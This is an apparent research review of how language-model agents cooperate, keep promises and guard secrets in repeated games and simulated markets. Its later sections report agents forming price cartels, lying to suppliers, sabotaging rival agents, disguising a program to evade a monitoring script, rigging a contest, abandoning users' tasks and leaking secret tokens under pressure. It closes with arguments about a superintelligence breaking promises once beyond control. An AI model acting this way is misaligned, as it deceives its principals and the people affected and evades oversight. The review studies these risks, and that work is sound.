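Steady cooperation cannot be an equilibrium at δ = 0.25, which is well below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. At this δ, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so luck may have affected the final populations, but the difference in cooperation is too large to be explained by luck.

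Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. As the chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to open with cooperation or continue it, and GPT-5 became less willing to return to it after cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 always played Forgiver, and Llama always played grim trigger. Grim trigger is an equilibrium even at 50%, where δ is exactly at the threshold, so Llama passed the theoretical test at every value without adjusting its strategy.

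*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a single-round game, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. So recent models distinguish between a single round and a continuing relationship, even if some respond poorly to how long the relationship is likely to last. When the study also gave the models a score for how similar their opponent was to them, most went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, as evidential decision theory would recommend for copies.

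### A known last round

When Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would last ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated with every opponent for nine rounds and defected in the last. The other four models cooperated in all ten. None of the five applied backward induction, which would have led them to defect from the first round.

Affonso found a similar split among newer models, which also knew they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with the 10–20% he cites for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. This near-constant defection is consistent with backward induction, but a model that treated each round as a separate game would play the same way.

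*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 behaved differently from each other in the last round.

Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. He acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The evidence would be stronger if a model first worked out in writing that defecting would earn more and then cooperated anyway. Even that would not be honour in the sense used here, because the players had made no promises.

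### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso's study is the broadest, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. He found that cooperation varied more with a model's developer than with its size, generation or reasoning ability.

The rates fell in newer versions of OpenAI's small models, from 50% (GPT-4o mini) to 6% (GPT-5 Mini) and 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano). But they rose in newer versions of Google's Flash models, from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 28% (Gemini 2.5) and 57% (Gemini 3). A firm that updated its trading agent to the next version of a model could therefore find that the agent behaves very differently with the same instructions.

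These figures appear to pool ten games about cooperation, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing, while the nine larger ones played only fixed strategies, once each. Affonso reports that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%, but some of this gap could be because they faced different opponents. The OpenAI and Google trends above are more reliable because all of those models were in the group of 16.

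Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. In Pal and colleagues' study, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's, it cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% after its opponent had defected, which he describes as rewarding defection. But his figures pool results from different games, including one about whether to go to a bar that is unpleasant when crowded, where it makes sense to do the opposite of everyone else. Differences in the prompts may also have contributed to the gap between the studies.

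Which company's models cooperate more also varies between studies. In every tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, the OpenAI model cooperated more than the Gemini model, but in Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini. So it seems safer to describe how a particular model behaves under particular conditions than to call a company's models cooperative or ruthless.

### Strategies written in advance

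Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied strategies that models wrote before playing, using a method that Richard Willis and colleagues had developed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He asked each of four newer models for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which the models then turned into Python programs. Each model's 75 programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

He used the results to simulate a population of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. In this kind of simulation, called a *Moran process*, players with higher scores are more likely to be copied, and each new copy replaces an existing player. The process continues until all the players have the same attitude. He ran the simulation 500 times for each condition.

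The models wrote aggressive strategies on request, so this experiment measures how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative ones, not whether the model would choose aggression. The neutral strategies are the best guide to that choice, and they cooperated with each other in 88% to 100% of moves.

When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the aggressive attitude won at most 27% of the runs, less than the 33% expected by chance. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two. The neutral strategies were nearly as cooperative as the cooperative ones, so it mattered little which of the two won.

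But when two-thirds of the players started out aggressive and 10% of moves were flipped at random, aggressive strategies won between 52% and 77% of the runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. The models' cooperative strategies could therefore resist aggression in favourable conditions but had little or no advantage in noisy, hostile ones.

Zúñiga Bolívar mentions a later study by Willis and colleagues that seems to conflict with his. In that study, agents in populations of hundreds copied successful behaviour, and newer models led to worse results for the group. The size of the population or the way strategies spread might explain the difference.

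### Do models play like people?

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found that most of the five small open models they tested cooperated more than people did, unlike the Q-learners in the other experiments. They copied an earlier experiment in which people chose between blue and yellow for 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Some people kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one each round.

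People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners, who could not reciprocate or retaliate in later rounds. Most of the models did not cooperate less with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. Gemma 7B's rate fell slightly, as people's did, from 93% to 88%.

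The experiment provides little evidence about larger models, and it seems to include only one 100-round game per model and version. The researchers also told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have affected their play. Even so, a model that cooperates as much with strangers as with a long-term partner isn't reciprocating, and an average cooperation rate would not show this.

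### Have the models just read about the game?

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma could repeat what was in its training data instead of working out what to do. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory could not have helped much in their tournaments, because the chance of the game ending varied and the models faced opponents that do not appear in the literature. This rules out a memorised list of moves, but the models could still have followed memorised advice, such as defecting when the game is likely to end soon, which is common in writing about the game.

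Many researchers try to disguise the game by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with letters or colours. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which puts models in a network of neighbours, uses green and brown for this reason. But a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs, particularly if they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Zúñiga Bolívar went further by presenting the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, with no game-theoretic language. The model wrote a strategy for that situation and then translated it into a strategy for the game. The table gives the percentage of noise-free runs in which aggressive strategies took over the population.

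| Model | Equal start, game described openly | Equal start, disguised | Aggressive majority, game described openly | Aggressive majority, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 24 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 36 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 22 | 46 |

Aggressive strategies did better when the game was disguised for all four models, though never better than chance. At least for GPT-5.4 Mini, the reason appears to be that an "aggressive" trader in a realistic setting cooperates enough to keep the deal going. When the model knew the game, its aggressive strategies defected almost constantly and earned only about 1.1 points a round against its cooperative ones, because those retaliated. Its disguised aggressive strategies earned 2.4. Tests that name the game may therefore underestimate how well a model can exploit others.

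Changing the payoffs also tests whether a model is following a memorised rule. Pal and colleagues set the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 and the sucker's payoff at 0, and made defecting earn x points more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. The grim-trigger threshold is then x/10, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain as x rises from 0 to 10. Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 generally became less cooperative or less forgiving as x rose, and GPT-5 almost always defected at the highest values. Llama's responses varied without a clear pattern. Claude used Forgiver at every value below 10.

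The same team asked the models to respond to the last two rounds instead of only the last one, because researchers have published much less about such strategies. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still gave answers that formed equilibria sustaining full cooperation, but Gemini and Llama did not. This suggests that at least some models can do reasonably well when there is less published work to copy.

Small changes in wording often had larger effects than changes in the game. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already told the models their reward was their total number of points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection. Adding "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. Even mentioning a 1% chance of ending moved Llama from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger, although the game was still very long.

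The setting also affects how much models cooperate. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), models played attackers and defenders and mostly defected, though Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that showing models more of the past weakens their intention to cooperate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing each result under several personas, wordings and memory formats before drawing conclusions, which seems like good advice given the findings above.

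The sensitivity to wording is probably the most practical of these results for a firm that uses a trading agent. An instruction very similar to "maximise profit", which sounds harmless, ended cooperation in three of the five models.

### Does stronger reasoning reduce cooperation?

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared them with ordinary models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in several economic games. Each company's reasoning model cooperated less than its ordinary model. Groups of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 earned less than groups of GPT-4o, but in mixed groups o1 earned more by taking advantage of GPT-4o's cooperation.

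Pairs such as o1 and GPT-4o, however, differ in more than reasoning. Affonso made a closer comparison by testing two models both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5's two versions cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Cooperation did not fall much in either model, though the versions without extended reasoning also wrote some explanation before choosing, which may have narrowed the gap.

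Other results suggest that reasoning makes a model respond more to its circumstances. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the opponent's strategy had a larger effect on reasoning models than on ordinary ones. The study also included a *harmony game*, in which cooperating is always the better move. Only the reasoning models cooperated every time, so some of the ordinary models' choices in the main experiment may have come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

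If so, stronger reasoning should lower cooperation in single-round games, in last rounds and with partners that never retaliate, since defecting scores higher in each case. It should lower cooperation less in a long game with a partner that reciprocates. That prediction depends on the model recognising what kind of partner it has.

### Does a model's picture of its opponent guide its moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked their models to explain every move and collected nearly 32,000 explanations. Two language models classified a tenth of them. Across the seven tournaments, Google's models mentioned how long the game might last in about 95% of their explanations, and OpenAI's models did so in about 76%. Both companies' models discussed the opponent in about three-quarters of their explanations.

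The researchers conclude that this reasoning affected the moves. The link is plausible for Gemini, which defected more when the end was close and mentioned the end in nearly all of its explanations for those moves. It is less convincing for GPT-4o mini, which in one explanation noted the 75% chance that the game would end and then decided to cooperate because this could build trust. An explanation can also justify a move that the model would have made anyway.

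Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined the order of events within a model's reasoning. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. They showed the model the last ten rounds and told it that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another.

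The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in multiple-choice form, what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications and the average probability of making the best move, before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
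|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 88 | 27 | 83 |
| Always defects | 91 | 96 | 34 | 94 |
| Random | 0 | 26 | 32 | 87 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 21 | 41 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 | 71 | 35 |

The model tended to change its view of its opponent before changing its intended move. Against a player that always cooperated, the model's view settled a median of 40% of the way through its reasoning, while its choice of move settled only at the end. In one such game, the model cooperated for seven rounds, inferred that the opponent would never retaliate, and defected in the remaining 23 rounds.

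Removing individual sentences from the reasoning also changed what the model was likely to write afterwards. The researchers say the model's beliefs guide its decisions but are not their only cause. That seems fair, because the model played well against the random player and grim trigger even though it usually misidentified them. Defection is always the best reply to a random player, and it is also the best reply to grim trigger once a defection has set it off.

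The exception was tit-for-tat, against which reasoning made the model play worse. At δ = 0.7, cooperating steadily with tit-for-tat is worth 10 points in total, and always defecting is worth 7.3. Even after both players have defected, one cooperative move restores cooperation and is worth 7 points, against 3.3 for continuing to defect. But as mutual defections filled the ten-round history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. By the last ten rounds, its probability of defecting had reached 73%.

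In 95% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning but abandoned it. Tit-for-tat can be hard to identify because, against constant defection, it makes exactly the same moves as a constant defector. The model could have told the two apart by cooperating once and seeing how the other player responded.

This was one fairly small model, and all its opponents played fixed strategies. Larger models may be better at recognising reciprocity. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to cooperate after cooperation and rarely does otherwise, which suggests that some models can play well without identifying their opponent. Still, someone reading the small model's reasoning could have seen where it went wrong with tit-for-tat, which is useful for anyone supervising an agent.

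The written reasoning was incomplete, though. The researchers also used a method that estimates, from a model's internal activity, which words it is disposed to produce. In one game against tit-for-tat, the method detected words about exploitation 605 *tokens* (words or parts of words) before the model wrote any. In 71% of rounds, it detected words about punishment when the model wrote none.

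## Do AI agents keep their promises to each other?

Most of the models in these experiments chose their moves without talking to the other player, so they had no promises to keep or break. Trading agents can talk, so before a swap, A might write to B, "I'll deliver if you do." Whether B should believe this depends largely on what A would lose by breaking the promise.

### Why a bare promise changes nothing

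Suppose A and B will trade only once and A promises to deliver. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, so A still does better by cheating, whatever B does. B also learns nothing about A's plans from the promise. If A is honest, B's delivery raises A's payoff from 0 to 3. If A plans to cheat, A gains even more from B's delivery, because its payoff rises from 1 to 5. Both kinds of agent would therefore make the same promise, so B should ignore it. Game theorists call this *cheap talk*, meaning a message that has no direct effect on the payoffs and that nobody enforces.

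Cheap talk can matter more in a repeated game, where A's best strategy depends on what it expects from B. Suppose A thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability μ (mu) and otherwise always cheats. If B always cheats, A scores 1 point less in total by playing grim trigger than by always cheating. If B plays grim trigger, A scores (4δ − 2) / (1 − δ) points more. At δ = 0.8 this gain is 6 points, so A should play grim trigger if μ is above 1/7, or about 14%. A friendly message that raised μ from 10% to 20% would be enough to start cooperation. At δ = 0.55, μ would have to be above 69%.

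But a cheat would send the same friendly message, so the message can raise μ only if A has some other reason to believe it, such as experience with similar agents that meant what they said.

### Fines and reputations

A fine can give an agent a reason to keep its promise even in a single round. If a court or trading platform fines any agent f points for cheating, delivering becomes the dominant move once f exceeds 2, as with the deposit described earlier. A fine between 1 and 2 deters an agent only from cheating another cheat, which gains it just 1 point before the fine. With a fine of 1.5, one agent can cheat and earn 3.5 while the other delivers and earns nothing, and neither gains by changing its move.

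Courts make mistakes, so the fine may have to be larger. If the court catches a share d of cheats and wrongly fines a share e of honest agents, the fine f must satisfy (d − e) × f > 2. With 90% of cheats caught and 10% of honest agents fined, f must be above 2.5.

Reputation can replace the court if the agents will trade again. Suppose A meets a new partner every day. When A cheats, its later partners find out with probability q, and from then on A and its partners always cheat each other. If they don't find out, they continue to trust A. Cheating gains A 2 points today. If the news spreads, A earns 1 point a round instead of 3 from tomorrow on, a loss worth 2δ / (1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

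q × 2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

At δ = 0.8, q has to be at least 0.25, so honesty can pay even if three breaches in four never become known.

False accusations make reputation less effective. If an honest agent loses its good name by mistake with probability e each round, the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ + 2e. The error rate is doubled because honesty protects A's good name less reliably, and because that name is worth less to A if A may lose it anyway.

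| δ | Lowest q, no false accusations | Lowest q, 5% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

This all assumes that A cannot escape its bad reputation. A person can't easily change identity, but a firm can replace its agent or restart it under a new name in seconds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with groups of Claude models, points out that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. One remedy would be to attach the reputation to the agent's principal, who is harder to replace.

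Other agents also have to notice the breach. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the liar eventually contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A dishonest agent might therefore keep its reputation among weaker models even when they have the evidence to detect its lies.

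Making agents more suspicious would not solve the problem. Anthropic also asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in groups failed to share what they knew or to give enough weight to what others told them, and more suspicion would probably have made this worse.

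Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested the effect of reputation in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent decides how much to give another and the recipient gets twice that amount. A donor gains from giving only if later partners reward it, so the agents could see how their partners had recently behaved. Each new generation learned from the strategies of the most successful earlier agents. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, but results also varied between runs of the same model. When agents could spend some of their resources to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to earn more. These models are now two years old, and their successors may rank differently.

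### Talking before playing

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players chose "split" (cooperate) or "steal" (defect), with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Four small open models played 160 games of 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, both players spoke once, in Portuguese, and then chose at the same time.

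Both players split in about 74% of rounds. In fewer than 11%, one player stole while the other split. The researchers gave the small models 20 personalities. Models with trusting or dutiful personalities, including a woman for whom keeping her word mattered most, cooperated most consistently. Models with detached or risk-loving personalities were more likely to take advantage of GPT-4.1 mini. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games, while the two Gemma models varied more.

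Leon and colleagues classified the conversations by topic and mood but didn't count promises. At least one player stole in about 26% of rounds, so promises to split could have been broken in at most that share of rounds. Talk of friendship tended to go with splitting, and talk of money or revenge with stealing. This doesn't show that friendly talk caused cooperation, because a model that already intended to split might also talk in a friendlier way. Players talked in every round, so the experiment also doesn't show how they would have behaved without talking.

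Anthropic reports that when its agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Identical models tend to reason alike, so if one finds a reason to break an agreement, the others are likely to find it too. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, and agents built on different models might behave differently.

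### Broken price agreements

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has counted broken agreements between agents. In its game Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, each trying to make as much money as it can. They can email each other and complain to a management that never intervenes. In July 2026, the players were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, they knew that their rivals were AIs but not which model was behind each human name.

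Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Andon Labs' totals in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 played six arena games, and Andon Labs confirms in its September follow-up, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), that the model proposed or joined price cartels in all six.

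Inc. Russia describes how the first agreement collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched Sol's price. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking it.

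The prices help explain why the agreement was so fragile. Suppose the three sellers had been sharing customers equally, and that all customers switch to the cheapest machine. By charging a cent less, Sol sells three times as many bottles at a profit of 64 cents each, so it earns $1.92 for every 65 cents it would have earned by keeping its word. If its rivals match the new price the next day, Sol then loses only one cent a bottle, and the extra $1.27 from the first day would cover that loss for 127 days. To make breaking the agreement unprofitable, the rivals would have had to respond much more harshly than by matching the price.

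Opus 5 sometimes made promises it already planned to break. Inc. Russia reports that the model negotiated minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable products. This is stronger evidence of dishonesty than breaking a promise it had first intended to keep.

We still can't tell from the totals which model is the most honest, because they don't include the number of agreements each model made. An agent that makes 30 agreements and breaks 11 keeps its word more often than one that makes two and breaks both. Inc. Russia also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the games are more a source of individual observations than a firm basis for comparing models.

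There is also little sign that breaking agreements raised profits. Opus 5's record average balance of $11,182, which some reports link to its broken truces, came from games it played alone, according to Andon Labs' figures. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the competitive games and paid customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5.

The next version of Opus, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved very differently. In four arena games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. But it was not always honest. In one solo run, it told a supplier that it was paying another supplier $1.00 for each soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the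 number up. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

### Sabotage, truces and a tournament

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model each had to translate the same Python program on a shared server into a different programming language. The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the agents would fail. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model and gave the agents four hours per run.

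Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts and writing scripts that kept shutting down rival programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a solution, while the rest were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Anthropic's text gives no exact truce rates for the other models, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours.

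To reach a truce, the agents had to realise that the others were following conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. They often did this by leaving messages in the shared code. They apologised, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

Mythos 5's result is encouraging, but a truce rate measures whether agents reach an agreement more than whether they keep it when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. In some runs, a Mythos agent first locked the others out, and the group later reversed this and agreed to a truce. These runs are more relevant because an agent that had already won gave up its advantage. Anthropic also warns that the Mythos models were not better in every way, since they were often quicker to lock out their rivals before settling the conflict.

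In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament. Each would write a version of the program in its own language, and they would keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents eventually lost, accepted the result and handed over the program.

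This is closer to honour in the sense used here. The two agents kept their agreement after they had lost, even though they could have served their original goals better by going back to sabotage.

### When honour means disloyalty

The two losing agents kept their word to another agent by giving up what their users had asked for. The title of one commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), summarizes the problem. A user may find that an agent has given up its assigned task to keep a promise the user never saw.

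The agents had some excuse, because their three orders conflicted. At least two users were going to be disappointed, and a long fight might have left all three with a broken server. The users might well have agreed to a fair contest, but nobody asked them, and the contest was not entirely fair because the Rust agent had tried to choose tests it would win. The truces in which agents cleaned up and called for a human seem much better, since they ended the fight and let people decide.

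Price agreements raise the opposite problem, because keeping them harms customers. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its rivals by a cent, it broke a promise it should never have made, and customers paid slightly less than the agreed $2.15. A high rate of promise-keeping is therefore good only if the promises are acceptable to the agents' principals and to the people the promises affect.

Agents can most simply avoid this conflict by refusing to make promises that their principals have not authorised. Opus 5.5 did something like this when it rejected price agreements. A or its principal could also tell B in advance which promises A is allowed to make, so that B doesn't rely on one that A's principal will cancel. The rule would also have to cover informal agreements, because the Mythos 5 agents invented their tournament during the job, without any contract.

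### Would a superintelligent AI keep its word?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a bargain with a young AI that people can still switch off and that does not care what they want. People let the AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a fair share of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break this promise because it would have neither the character nor the incentive to keep it.

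Yudkowsky and Soares trace human honesty to evolution. Keeping promises earns people a good reputation, but the benefits come much later, and natural selection has difficulty producing genes that make people honest only when their reputation is at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would happen to give AI systems the same dislike. They add that even humans often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as European colonists did when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

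The argument about incentives resembles the earlier example of the car buyer who pays first. People keep their side of the bargain by letting the AI grow, and the AI then decides whether to keep its own. In the reputation formula, A benefited from honesty because it could lose 2 points in every later round after a breach. If nobody can punish a superintelligence, it loses nothing by breaking its promise, so it doesn't benefit from honesty at any value of q or δ.

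One reply is that a superintelligence might still care about its reputation, because it could trade with other powerful AIs. It would then have a reason to keep promises to partners that can punish it or refuse to deal with it. It is less clear why those partners would care if it broke a promise to people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a car salesman who is honest with mechanics but dishonest with customers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one.

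Another reply is that people could require the AI to make a binding commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept for the sake of argument that the AI could do this, but say that people could not check whether it had. They give the example of an $8,000 car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. It is worth buying only if the chance that it works is at least 80%. A salesman who can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one, so the chance falls well below 80%. FairBot avoids this problem because it proves what the other program will do before it cooperates, but people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to do the same. They also couldn't rely on tools the AI supplied for reading its mind, since the AI might be mistaken about them or have designed them to mislead.

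People could instead hand over power in small steps and stop if the AI broke its word. The AI would then gain little from breaking its word at any step and would lose all the later steps, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But this works only while people can still stop, and the AI may know better than they do when they no longer can. From then on, it is like a player who knows the round is the last. The method looks promising for today's agents, because their principals control the computers they run on, but much weaker for an AI that has escaped this control.

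A third reply is that developers can train an AI to value its promises. Unlike natural selection, training can directly reward honesty that brings no other advantage. The behaviour of some current models gives this some support. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of the rounds it knew were the last, and some Mythos 5 agents accepted defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this character to fail as the AI becomes superintelligent. They think training on promises could leave it with a distorted version of the value, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream instead of a desire for more descendants.

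They also argue that we should think of the weaker AI as a different person from the smarter one it becomes, much as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. The vending-machine games are a mild example of how much can change between versions. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game, while Opus 5.5 refused to join any. This improvement suggests that developers can alter this part of a model's character, but it also means that we can't infer much from one version's promise about what the next will do.

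The experiments so far cannot settle this disagreement, because none of the agents in them was beyond human control. Further experiments could show whether models become more or less reliable as they grow more capable, particularly if researchers tested promises that the model could break without anyone finding out. The incentive argument looks strong for an AI that does not care about people and nobody can stop. The character argument is more open, because it rests on a prediction, which nobody has yet been able to test, about how values learned in training will change.

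## Can AI agents keep secrets, and from whom?

An agent loses little by breaking a promise if nobody finds out, so its honesty depends partly on what it can hide. Hiding information involves two abilities, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. *Guarding* a secret means keeping information from outsiders on the principal's behalf. *Concealment* means sharing information with another agent while hiding it from an observer. The observer may be a thief, in which case concealment helps the principal, or it may be the principal.

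### A secret in exchange for help

In November 2026, news outlets reported that AE Studio, an American technology company, had run an experiment on guarding. The experiment was inspired by an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

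AE Studio asked nine coding agents, each built on a different model, to repair a faulty pricing service. Each agent held a private *token*, a string of characters that works like a password, and had explicit instructions not to share it. The agents could visit a forum where a "swarm" of 24 other agents had the solution. To get it, an agent had to post its token and run the forum's setup script, which could have contained anything.

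TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports the rates for this forum and for an ordinary help forum. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* adds a test in which nobody told the agents about the forum.

| Situation | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm forum, 181 trials | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
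| Swarm forum not mentioned, 49 runs | 3 runs (6%) | 5 runs (10%) |

In the last test, 80% of the agents opened the forum anyway and 59% signed up. A social media post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) attributes this to leftover notes the agents came across.

The swarm was offering a trade that would benefit the agent at its principal's expense. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing the service alone and a 90% chance with help, and its training makes a finished job worth 10 points to it. Help is then worth 5 points to the agent and, if the repair is worth $1,000 to the firm, $500 to the firm. But if posting the token creates a 10% chance of a $20,000 theft, the firm loses $2,000 on average, so the trade leaves it $1,500 worse off even though the agent gains. The agent will refuse only if its training or instructions make keeping the secret worth more than 5 points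 to it. Economists call this *moral hazard*, when one party makes a decision and another bears the loss.

If this explanation is right, giving the agent more to lose should produce more bad trades, even if the firm's loss stays the same. AE Studio told some of the agents that this was their final attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about desperate employees, and a prompt that describes a desperate situation may be enough to make them act like those employees, so the result doesn't show that the agents wanted to avoid replacement.

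The difference between 15% and 2% is also hard to interpret. If nobody on the ordinary forum asked for a token, the comparison measures the effect of being offered a trade, and the 24 agents may have added nothing. Testing a forum where a single agent makes the same demand would show how much the number of agents mattered.

The trade was risky even for the agent, which had to hand over the token before it got any help, like the car buyer who pays before seeing the title. Repetition wouldn't protect it much either, because tit-for-tat works only if the agent still has something to withhold, and it can't take back a secret the other side already knows.

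### Which agents leaked, and which owned up

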